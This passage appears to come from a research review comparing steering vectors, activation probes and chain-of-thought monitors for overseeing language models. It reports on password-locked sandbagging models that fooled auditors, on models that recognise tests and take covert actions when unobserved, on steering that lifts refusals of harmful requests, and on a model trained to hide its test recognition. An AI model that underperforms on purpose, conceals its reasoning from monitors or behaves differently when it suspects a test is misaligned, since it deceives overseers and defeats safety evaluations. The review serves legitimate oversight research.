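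Prompting did about as well as contextual steering overall. On ten of the eleven tasks, Qwen averaged 86.8% with an explicit instruction and 86.3% with contextual steering. The eleventh task was to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Instructions succeeded 4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model, while further training on the same ten examples never exceeded 2% and contextual steering reached 65% to 88%. Contextual steering also beat instructions by a wide margin at making models refuse toxic requests. Prompting was better at translation, which the models do when asked. These results fit the objection to *AxBench* that steering is most useful when a model doesn't follow instructions.

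The learned strengths also made random directions much more effective. Adding a random direction at a fixed strength left Qwen's average at 32.0%, about the same as without steering. With learned strengths, random directions raised the average to 72.4%, achieving roughly three quarters of the improvement that the proper directions gave. Good control from this method is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the behaviour.

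*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 23 methods on the two models from *AxBench*, measuring how clearly the concept appeared and the side effects on language quality, general abilities and safety. No steering method expressed the concept more clearly than prompting without also doing more damage. The paper didn't test contextual steering, but a related method that varies its strength from token to token raised the concept grade on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. Methods that learn the intervention generally balanced concept expression against side effects better than those that compute it directly, such as the difference of means. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the balance could be different in a frontier model.

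### Inputs that move the wrong way

All of these scores are averages, so a vector can score well even if it shifts many inputs in the wrong direction. If a vector shifts 60% of inputs by 2 points in the intended direction and 40% by 1 point in the opposite direction, the average shift is still a positive 0.8 points. A developer who adds the "calm" vector to the coding agent would want to know whether it makes some runs more likely to end in cheating.

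In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how steering affected individual inputs. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and values, in which one answer shows a trait and the other does not. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with the difference of means at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they recorded how much the model favoured the answer with the trait at each strength, then fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that question. Every dataset contained questions with negative slopes, and in several they made up almost half.

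Part of the variation came from the answer format. On some datasets the model was much easier to steer when the answer with the trait was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels, which should have kept the vector from favouring either letter. The bias affects how far steering shifts the model's answers, so it is separate from any preference the model has for one letter before steering.

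They also applied vectors to prompts that told the model to show or avoid the trait. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt usually stayed easy to steer, but the effect was weaker on average and largely disappeared for some behaviours.

Later work has made these failures easier to predict. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these datasets in the same Llama model and found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Developers can check both conditions before steering. These checks help predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, but they are less useful for predicting whether steering will work on a particular input.

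Changing the prompts used to train a steering vector doesn't seem to make it reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven kinds of prompt. All seven produced vectors that had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Braun argues that this happens because some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction in the activations.

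*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) puts the failures down to sharp curvature, meaning that the effect of a push changes quickly as the activation changes. If $g$ is the effect of a small push along the steering vector, and $k$ is the curvature in that direction, an activation that starts a distance $d$ further along has an effect of about

$$g + kd$$

With $g = 1$ and $k = -4$, a push helps at the first activation. At another activation half a unit further along, the effect is 1 − 2 = −1, so the same push does harm. If the developer pushed the first input that far, further pushing would harm it too, so the strength a developer can safely use depends on where the input starts.

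### Choosing the strength

Weak steering leaves the output unchanged, while strong steering damages it. In *AxBench*, answers became less relevant to the instruction with every increase in strength, whichever method the researchers used. Steering at later layers made the intended concept steadily clearer as strength increased, but at earlier layers the concept became clearer only up to a point and then faded.

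Yang and colleagues found the same link between effect and damage across a wider range of measures. They also tested vectors built from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept often appeared as clearly as it did in English, but the answers lost more relevance and fluency. A developer who checked only for the concept would overestimate how well the vector worked in these languages.

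There may be no steering strength that works for every input. If one input needs a strength of 2 and produces incoherent text at 5, while another needs at least 6, any fixed strength will fail on at least one of them. Hsu and colleagues found a similar problem within a single answer. They asked models to return text in JSON, a strict machine-readable format. Two fields had to be steered in opposite directions and a third copied exactly. No fixed strength could do all of this, and many strengths that would have worked on ordinary text broke the format. Contextual steering changed both fields and kept the format intact.

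Contextual steering can still badly damage a model's performance on other tasks. When Hsu and colleagues used it to make Llama-3.1-70B refuse toxic requests, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 88 percentage points to 4%. Steering at a fixed strength reduced MMLU accuracy by only 6 points, but reduced translation performance by 61 points. The researchers chose the steering strengths based on how well each produced the target behaviour, with no penalty for damage to other tasks.

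### Damage to safety behaviour

Steering for a harmless trait can also weaken a model's refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without steering, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4% of harmful requests. Steering it towards "self-awareness" raised this to 42%, and adding simple jailbreaks raised it to 80%. Refusals tended to weaken more when the steering vector overlapped with the model's refusal direction. Removing the overlapping part reduced this effect, which is good evidence that the overlap was partly responsible.

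The refusal component doesn't account for all of the harm, since removing it from the steering vector does not fully restore safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) therefore searches for the harmful component directly. It optimises a direction so that removing that direction from the steering vector preserves both the model's safety behaviour and the vector's intended effect. This may work better because refusal can involve more than one direction.

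Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Steering can have the same effect. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), earlier researchers found that vectors for writing insecure code could also bring out harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. The paper adds that steered models can give more usable harmful answers than models fine-tuned on the same behaviour. Anyone who steers a model therefore needs to test its safety again, even if the target behaviour has no obvious connection with safety.

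### Persona vectors

Developers may also want to control traits that a model picks up by accident during further training. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), research from Anthropic, studies traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The method needs only a description of the trait in words, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). An automated procedure uses the description to produce one set of answers that shows the trait and another that doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets.

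Developers can use the vector to track the trait as well as to steer it. If the model's average activation moves along the sycophancy vector during training, the model is probably becoming more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues found that models with larger shifts showed more of the trait in their answers. A developer who sees such a shift can subtract the vector whenever the model runs. This suppresses the trait, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it sometimes also lowered MMLU scores.

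The researchers had better results when they steered towards the unwanted trait during training. Suppose that fitting the training data would move the model 2 units towards sycophancy. If the researchers add those 2 units, the model can fit the data without learning the shift, so training is less likely to change the parameters that way. When they remove the vector after training, the model is less sycophantic than it would have been. This preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector afterwards, but it only protects against traits that someone has named before training starts.

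### Steering a model to mention its cues

Steering might also make chains of thought more useful to a monitor by getting models to mention influences they would otherwise leave out. Earlier work had reported some success with this. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026), Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tested how far that success extends to other models, questions and cues. They ran a version of the hint test on three open models, using cues that all pointed to wrong answers, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or an insider's tip. A language model judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue.

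Steering reliably increased mentions only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. It raised the share of that model's runs that mentioned the professor cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU and 10 on a set of reasoning problems, but only 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, steering added a mention in 22% of runs and removed one in 16%. For Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, the changes were mostly close to zero.

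Where steering worked, it hardly mattered how the researchers had built the vector. A vector built from one cue or dataset worked about as well on another as a vector built for that purpose. A vector trained only to make the model write that it would consider the hints in the problem, without naming any cue, also worked about as well. This suggests that the vectors capture something more general than a single cue, such as a professor's opinion. The size of the effect depended mainly on the questions and cue being tested, but the researchers also steered at different layers in different settings, so the layer may explain some of these differences. Side effects were modest, with accuracy falling by at most 7 percentage points and the share of incoherent or repetitive chains rising by 2 to 3 points on average.

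Nguyen and colleagues considered whether steering might draw the model's attention to the cue and make it follow the cue more often. There was little sign of this on MMLU, where Gemma 3 12B chose the cued answer in 32% of runs before steering and 35% after. Among the runs that chose the cued answer, the share that did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%, which looks like a large gain in faithfulness.

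The runs that did *not* choose the cued answer make the result less impressive. Mentions across all runs rose from 62% to 89%. Combining this with the figures above gives approximate rates for the two groups:

| Runs on MMLU | Mentioned the cue, unsteered | Mentioned the cue, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cued answer | 69% | 95% |
| Chose another answer | 59% | 86% |

Steering increased mentions by about the same amount whether or not the model chose the cued answer. A model that considers the professor's opinion and rejects it is right to mention it, so some of the extra mentions in the second row may be faithful. But if a monitor treated every mention as a sign that the model had followed the cue, steering would raise its true positive rate from 69% to 95% and its false positive rate from 59% to 86%. The product of its true positive and true negative rates, the main score in OpenAI's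 monitorability suite, would fall from about 0.28 to 0.13. A better monitor would assess the statements about the cue in the chain of thought, but the study did not test whether steering makes those statements more accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning a cue doesn't show that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They also didn't select questions on which the cue had changed the answer, so some runs may have chosen the cued option for other reasons. A stricter test would run each question several times with the cue and several times without it. It would then compare how often the model says the cue influenced it when the cue changes its answers and when it doesn't. If steering raised both rates equally, it would only be making the model talk more about cues.

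## Which method does best when they are tested on the same problem?

Most of the experiments described so far tested one method at a time, on different models and behaviours, so their scores can't show which method is better. A few studies have tested text monitors and probes on the same runs of the same model. Probes usually do better when researchers can train them on labelled examples that resemble the test data. On unfamiliar data, no method is consistently best. Almost none of these comparisons include steering.

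### Predicting whether a model will refuse

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. Each method had to predict from the request and the chain of thought whether the final answer would be a refusal. This is difficult because the models sometimes wrote that a request was illegal and then answered it anyway. The models were open, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and other developers had fine-tuned them on reasoning problems, which tends to weaken a model's earlier safety training.

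The probe was a logistic regression. Its input was the last layer's activation at the end of the latest sentence, reduced from thousands of numbers to 50. The text monitors included GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, several classifiers built to recognise harmful text, and ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the same labels as the probe. Seven graduate students in computer science also took part.

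In the test with the students, the researchers trained the probe on 100 labelled examples and tested every method on 60 more. The probe had the highest F1 score, ahead of the students and of GPT-4.1, even when GPT-4.1 had the same 100 examples in its prompt. Students who had seen the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. Interviews suggested that the first group had picked up irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning. One student said that studying the examples properly would have taken 20 hours.

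The table shows results from a larger test without the students. F1 here measures how well a method picks out refusals, which were usually the rarer outcome. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) averages precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

| Reasoning model | F1, probe | F1, best text method | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text method |
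|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 0.691 | 0.521 | 0.733 | 0.587 |
| s1.1-14B | 0.548 | 0.468 | 0.586 | 0.584 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.751 | 0.666 | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.563 | 0.440 | 0.527 | 0.532 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.580 | 0.524 | 0.542 | 0.611 |

The probe has the best F1 for every model, but by PR-AUC it has no lead on s1.1-14B and does worse than a text classifier on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its higher F1 on those two models seems to come mostly from a better threshold. The evidence that activations hold more information than the text is good for s1.1-7B, where the probe led by both measures on all three benchmarks Chan and colleagues used. The evidence is weaker for the other models.

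The probe also worked before the model had finished reasoning. As it received more of the chain of thought, its F1 on the 7-billion-parameter model rose steadily from about 0.50 with no reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues infer that the model may settle early on whether to comply. But even with no reasoning, the probe scored about as well as the best text methods did on the same benchmark with the complete chain of thought. It had probably learned which kinds of request this particular model tends to answer, which a monitor can't do without examples from the model.

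In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and six newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Their probes were small neural networks that combined several layers and kept the strongest signal from anywhere in the prompt or the reasoning. Three language models read the chains of thought and predicted whether the answers would be harmful. The best of the three had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the model it was judging, while probes trained on the model's own runs scored 0.93 to 0.97.

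In 3% to 12% of cases, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. These cases can be a large share of all harmful answers. If 15 answers in 100 are harmful and 3 of those follow safe-looking reasoning, a text monitor will tend to miss a fifth of the harmful answers. The probes caught only about 40% of harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning, at a false positive rate of 5%. They were therefore much less reliable than their average scores suggest in the cases where a developer would most want an alternative to reading the text.

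The probes also lost accuracy on another dataset. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained them on one collection of harmful and harmless text and tested them on another, called Aegis, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.88 for the Llama and Qwen models, but 0.31 and 0.46 for the two Gemma models. A second classifier could still recover the information from how the probe's score changed over the prompt and the reasoning. It reached 0.80 and 0.84 on the Gemma models without any training on Aegis. Across all the combinations of model and data they tried, this classifier helped most where the original probe did badly.

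### When does a model settle on its answer?

A model may reach its answer some time before it writes it down. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such a delay in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They cut chains of thought off at different points and tried to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, in three ways:

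- An attention probe read the activations up to that point.
- In *forced answering*, the researchers made the model itself answer at once, without the rest of its reasoning.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either named an option or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet settle the matter.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. On a question about the term "New World Order", for example, the probe was over 90% confident in option B before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

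To measure this difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain of thought. If the monitor gained 60 percentage points and the probe gained 15, the difference would be 0.45. A value near zero means that the two rose at about the same rate, though the probe could still be ahead by a constant amount throughout. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

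Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues after the model has settled on an answer. The comparison between the probe and the monitor is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the probe always gave its best guess, while the monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" until the text pointed to an answer. The researchers chose this rule so that the monitor wouldn't solve the questions itself. But if the aim is only to predict DeepSeek-R1's answer, solving the question is a sensible strategy, since a capable model usually gets easy questions right.

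Forced answering is better evidence than a probe that the remaining reasoning was unnecessary, because it removes that reasoning and the model still gives the same answer. A probe could find the answer in the activations even if the model would have changed its answer without further checking.

How hard a question is for the particular model seems to matter more than the type of question. Boppana and colleagues also tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux. The gap between probe and monitor was narrower for the smaller models, especially in the first half of their reasoning, presumably because they had to work out answers that the largest model could recall. This fits the argument that hard tasks lead models to write out their reasoning.

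Visible hesitation was also a modest sign of real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of its steps when the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. But a monitor can't use hesitation to tell when the model changed its mind, because which came first varied with the model, the questions and the analysis settings.

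Chrabąszcz and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem would be wrong, rather than what the answer would be. The probes had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on one benchmark and 0.31 to 0.76 on another, well below their scores for harmful answers. Classifiers that tracked the probe's score during the reasoning were nearly as good after 5% of it as after all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that faulty reasoning is unstable from the start. A simpler possibility is that the classifiers detected difficult problems, which they could do before the model had made any mistake.

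### Nine tasks where reading falls short

Ivanova and colleagues built their nine tasks to help researchers develop methods that work when reading the chain of thought doesn't. They avoided labels based on a single run because a model can continue the same reasoning in different ways. For example, to label whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning, they had it continue its text 50 times from the same point and kept only cases where at least 45 continuations agreed.

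The comparison covered linear probes, attention probes, probes on sparse-autoencoder features, a word-counting classifier, and GPT-5.2 as a monitor. GPT-5.2 received a description of the task, either alone or with a few labelled examples. The table gives results for six of the tasks. Scores are g-mean² unless marked otherwise, and random flagging scores at most 0.25 on that measure.

| Question about the model | Same kind of data as in training | New kind of data |
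|---|---|---|
| Will it stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Monitors: AUROC 0.60 to 0.62 | All probes: AUROC above 0.90; monitors below chance |
| Did the user's opinion change its verdict? | Monitor 0.825, linear probe 0.809 | Monitors and probes at chance; word counts lost least |
| Did a professor's hint change its answer? | Monitor 0.77, linear probe 0.66, word counts 0.65, attention probe 0.60 | Attention probe 0.67, monitor 0.46, word counts 0.40 |
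| Will it later report more or less confidence than usual? | Nothing above 0.48; probes and word counts best | All near or below chance |
| Is this answer unusual for it? | Monitors ahead of probes | Most methods barely above chance |
| How undecided is it at this point? (share of variance explained) | Attention probe 0.42, monitors about 0.25, word counts 0.15 | All worse than always guessing the average |

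Probes have their clearest advantage on the first task. Qwen3-32B often reaches an answer, checks it and starts again. In one case it checked itself 13 times without changing its answer. A reader sees what looks like a conclusion each time and can't easily tell which one is final. On the new kind of data, GPT-5.2 predicted that the model was about to stop in at least 93% of cases, although it was about to stop in only half of them. The probes had learned from 46,160 examples, and the new data differed from their training data only in subject, since it consisted of mathematics puzzles and the training data covered other subjects.

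Probes also scored best at predicting whether Gemma 3 27B's next reply would use a command that the model had been told would delete it. In this task, a user repeatedly told the model that its answer to a puzzle was wrong. The probes and the monitors that gave confidence scores had similar AUROCs, so the probes' lead came from better thresholds. Only the attention probe did as well as the monitors at judging whether a chain of thought was unusually long for its question. The monitors probably did well because a language model can estimate how long a solution normally is.

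A detector could do well on the task about the user's opinion by recognising uncertainty, without finding anything specific to sycophancy. On the new data for that task, a classifier given only how uncertain the model had been during its reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.83.

Trained classifiers, including the word counts, beat the monitors on six of the nine tasks. A later version of the paper, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, adds human reviewers, monitors with optimised prompts, and a language-model agent that can use interpretability tools. It reports that the humans and the monitors often did no better than chance, and that the trained classifiers, the agent and the monitors each did best on some tasks.

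### Finding models that underperform on purpose

In all these studies, the researchers knew which behaviour to look for and had examples of it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real audit in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers based on Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B on most tests unless a password came before the prompt. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises that used tools. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave some models odd habits to confuse the blue team, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

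In 160 person-hours, the blue team read transcripts, tried prompts that might bring out hidden abilities, and ran a linear deception probe based on work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It judged only Oak correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce a weak model's outputs, so the mistakes in its transcripts looked genuine.

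The blue team would have made somewhat better judgements if it had given the probe more weight. The probe indicated deception in a sandbagging model on many tests, but it also reacted to the harmless double negatives. The team had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones, so it mostly discounted the probe.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. After training on a single correct answer, Cedar improved so much that the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one of the harmless models but lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, and finished with two right out of five. Later analysis showed that training on one correct example from the relevant test restored either sandbagger's full performance. Some of the harmless models improved too, so this kind of training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting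 it.

AISI's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, covers ten methods and rates those that use activations as more promising than those that use only outputs. The game's rules favoured that result, because the red team could train its models to defeat text-based monitoring but not detectors that read activations. The red team also trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge ruled out detection through the chain of thought. The game therefore shows that monitoring a model's text can fail against a determined developer, but not how a CoT monitor compares with a probe when a model underperforms without having been deliberately trained to. It also had only one blue team and too few models to give detection rates.

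### How fair are the comparisons?

A probe has usually been trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while a monitor gets a short description of the task and at most a few examples. Ivanova and colleagues warn that this gives trained methods an advantage and say that their results don't show that probes are better than language models. A text-only baseline trained on the same labels helps separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the activations.

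On Ivanova and colleagues' tasks, only the word-count classifier and the attention probe clearly beat chance on average on new data. Some of the probes' lead over GPT-5.2 must therefore come from training on labels. But on new data for the professor task, the attention probe scored 0.67 and the word-count classifier 0.40 with the same labels, which suggests that activations added something. Chan and colleagues found a similar gap on s1.1-7B, where their ModernBERT text classifier scored 0.436 on one benchmark and 0.650 on another, while the probe scored 0.691 and 0.737. A larger text model fine-tuned on the same labels would be a stronger test, since ModernBERT's scores varied a lot between training runs.

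The type of probe can matter as much as the choice between text and activations. Chan and colleagues' linear probe did well with one token's activation. Boppana and colleagues' linear probes also read one token at a time but performed near chance, so that study's findings depend on attention probes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes lost about 20 points of AUROC on average when they read only the last token. In two of these three studies, a researcher who tried only the weakest type of probe could have concluded that the activations held little information.

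Probes can also use information that the researchers meant to withhold. If a task hides the first half of a chain of thought, the monitor can't read it, but the activations in the second half still carry information about it. Ivanova and colleagues mention this as a pitfall in task design. It would make a probe seem to reveal more about the model when it only had access to more of the text.

The choice of tasks probably has the largest effect. Suppose a monitor classifies 95 of 100 ordinary runs correctly and a probe classifies 85 correctly. On a benchmark built from the five runs the monitor got wrong, the monitor scores zero, and the probe wins if it gets even one right. Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks that are hard for monitors, though they did not go that far. In an early version of the professor task, the hint could point to a wrong answer, and monitors reached an AUROC above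 0.96, partly by checking whether the answer was correct. The researchers then made the hint always point to the right answer. They say most of their tasks don't resemble realistic deployment, largely because monitors already do well on realistic tasks.

Reading a model's text seems to fail much less often outside such benchmarks. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that misleading chains of thought do occur on naturally worded prompts, but rarely. In the study of high-stakes conversations, where nobody had selected the data for being hard to read, the larger prompted monitors beat the probes. Chains of thought were also informative in most settings in OpenAI's monitorability suite, though it didn't include probes. Together, the results suggest that reading works well when the relevant evidence is in the conversation, and that a probe helps more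 with facts about the particular model, such as which requests it tends to answer or when it tends to stop.

Most of these results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues used two much larger models but studied only multiple-choice answers. The gap they found on easy questions grew with model size, so probes may become more useful as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out. It is equally possible that probes for harmful behaviour will work less well on larger models, but none of these comparisons tested that. Only the companies that build frontier models can run the same comparison on them.

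### Why steering is rarely in the same table

Unlike CoT monitors and probes, steering doesn't give each run a score. Its results are changes in the rate of a behaviour and in the quality of the output, which can't be compared directly with detection scores. *AxBench* measured both detection and steering, but scored them separately. Steering with the best-scoring probe doesn't solve this problem, because the best direction for detection is often a poor one for steering. Chan and colleagues say that their probe's success could be only a correlation, and they leave steering along its direction to future work.

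The auditing game came closest to using an intervention on activations as a detector. After the game ended, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, they added random noise to the models' activations. They reasoned that noise might disrupt sandbagging more than it disrupts real ability. They found the method promising but had no strong evidence that it would have changed the blue team's result.

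A fair three-way test would have all the methods predict how often the model would misbehave if some factor were different. For the coding agent, researchers could stop a run just after its last failed test and continue it 50 times. Suppose it cheats in 30 of the continuations. They then continue it another 50 times while steering away from the "desperate" direction, and 50 times while steering along a random direction with the same side effect on neutral text. If the agent cheats 12 times with the "desperate" steering and 27 times with the random steering, the "desperate" direction accounts for a drop of about 30 percentage points. The margin of error is about 18 points either way, so researchers would need to repeat this for many runs.

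The researchers would get a prediction from both the monitor and the probe before seeing these results. A monitor that attributes the cheating to the impossible time limit predicts that the agent will cheat less without it, and the researchers can test this by removing the limit and counting how often the agent cheats. If a probe's "desperate" score reflects a cause of the cheating, runs with higher scores should change more under steering. The researchers would have to give both methods the same number of labelled examples and choose the tasks before knowing where reading the chain of thought fails. Some of the tests should use codebases unlike those in the training data.

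Control needs a separate comparison because predicting cheating doesn't prevent it unless someone acts on the prediction. The simplest action is to discard the runs that a detector flags. If steering cuts cheating from 60 runs in 100 to 24 but also ruins one honest solution in ten, researchers could set each detector's threshold so that it also discards one honest solution in ten. A monitor that caught 70% of the cheating at that threshold would let 18 of the 60 cheating runs through, so it would do better than steering on those tasks.

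## What does each method show when a model suspects it is being tested?

Researchers have applied all three methods to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Suppose a developer tests the coding agent on a thousand tasks and sees no cheating. The agent may still cheat for customers if it behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Some test results have already become unusable for this reason. The blogger Willison quotes the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic left out the full results of three scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime, because the model had so often remarked that it was in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess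 a frontier model's alignment because of similar remarks. The newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A chain-of-thought monitor can detect only what the model says. Researchers use probes to look for recognition, and steering to find out whether recognition changes what the model does.

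### What models write about tests

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the chain of thought for remarks such as "This appears to be a test". The rates vary a lot. Heidari and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark MASK, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that Qwen3.5-27B remarked on the test-like form of the question in 34.5% of its MMLU answers and 7.5% of its replies to WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

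A low rate of spontaneous mentions can mean that the model took the test for real use, or that it recognised the test and didn't say so. Donnelly and colleagues report AISI's results for two Claude models. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned a test in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%, but when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Opus 4.6 was therefore better at recognising tests, even though it mentioned them less. The later answers don't show how often the models recognised tests at the time, because being asked encourages a model to look for clues that it may not have put together earlier.

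Measured rates of test awareness in closed models may also be too low because summaries of their reasoning can leave out remarks about being tested, as *Value Leakage* (2026) points out. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated test awareness in that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

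### Adding and removing the remarks

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI edited reasoning models' chains of thought to see whether remarks about being tested affect behaviour. They measured covert actions, in which a model does something it shouldn't and hides it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed signs of test awareness and less frequent when they added them. Training the models to be safer had also made them mention tests more often, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

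The edits changed the models' behaviour, but their effect inside the models is less clear. Deleting a remark about being tested may not remove that information from the activations, in which case the experiment underestimates the effect of awareness. Adding a remark could make the estimate too high, since "this may be a test of my honesty" also prompts the model to be honest.

*Value Leakage* has a similar ambiguity. Each prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". The note greatly reduced the influence of the models' own values on their answers, and almost all the models mentioned the evaluation more often. However, a model told it is being tested may react more strongly than one that only suspects it.

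Donnelly and colleagues also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who added remarks about being tested to open reasoning models' chains of thought, or removed them, and saw at most small effects on the answers. Because findings differ between experiments, developers can't apply a standard correction to test results and have to measure the effect for each model and behaviour.

### What the probes respond to

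Most probes for evaluation awareness use the difference between a model's mean activations on test prompts and on deployment prompts, which come from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 of these probes, one for each combination of six datasets and a model's 80 layers. It compared the best with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of probe to compare models of different sizes.

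Heidari and colleagues built a linear probe from only 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt began "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, the probe separated WildChat conversations from MASK questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But benchmark questions also look different from conversations, so the probe could be detecting that difference rather than a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

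*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested probes on deployment prompts written in the style of a benchmark. Standard probes classified more than 94% of these prompts as evaluations at every layer tested, and they missed tests written in a casual style. Probes learned to distinguish tests from deployment when their training data included both contexts in both formats, but even these probes classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, as deployment. Either the model did not recognise these prompts as tests or the probes failed to detect that it did. The results don't show which, because the labels record where a prompt came from, not how the model interpreted it.

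Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's score for each prompt with how openly the model's reply mentioned being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models random directions correlated at least as strongly. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch between the probe and the replies than it seems, because nearly all the replies had the same openness score. If 6% of replies score 1 and the rest score 0, even a probe that ranked all the 1s at the top would have a correlation of only about 0.41. If 0.2% score 1, the maximum is below 0.08.

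### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues tried to get better labels by training a model to reveal when it recognises a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. A system prompt told the model that it belonged to the fictional family.

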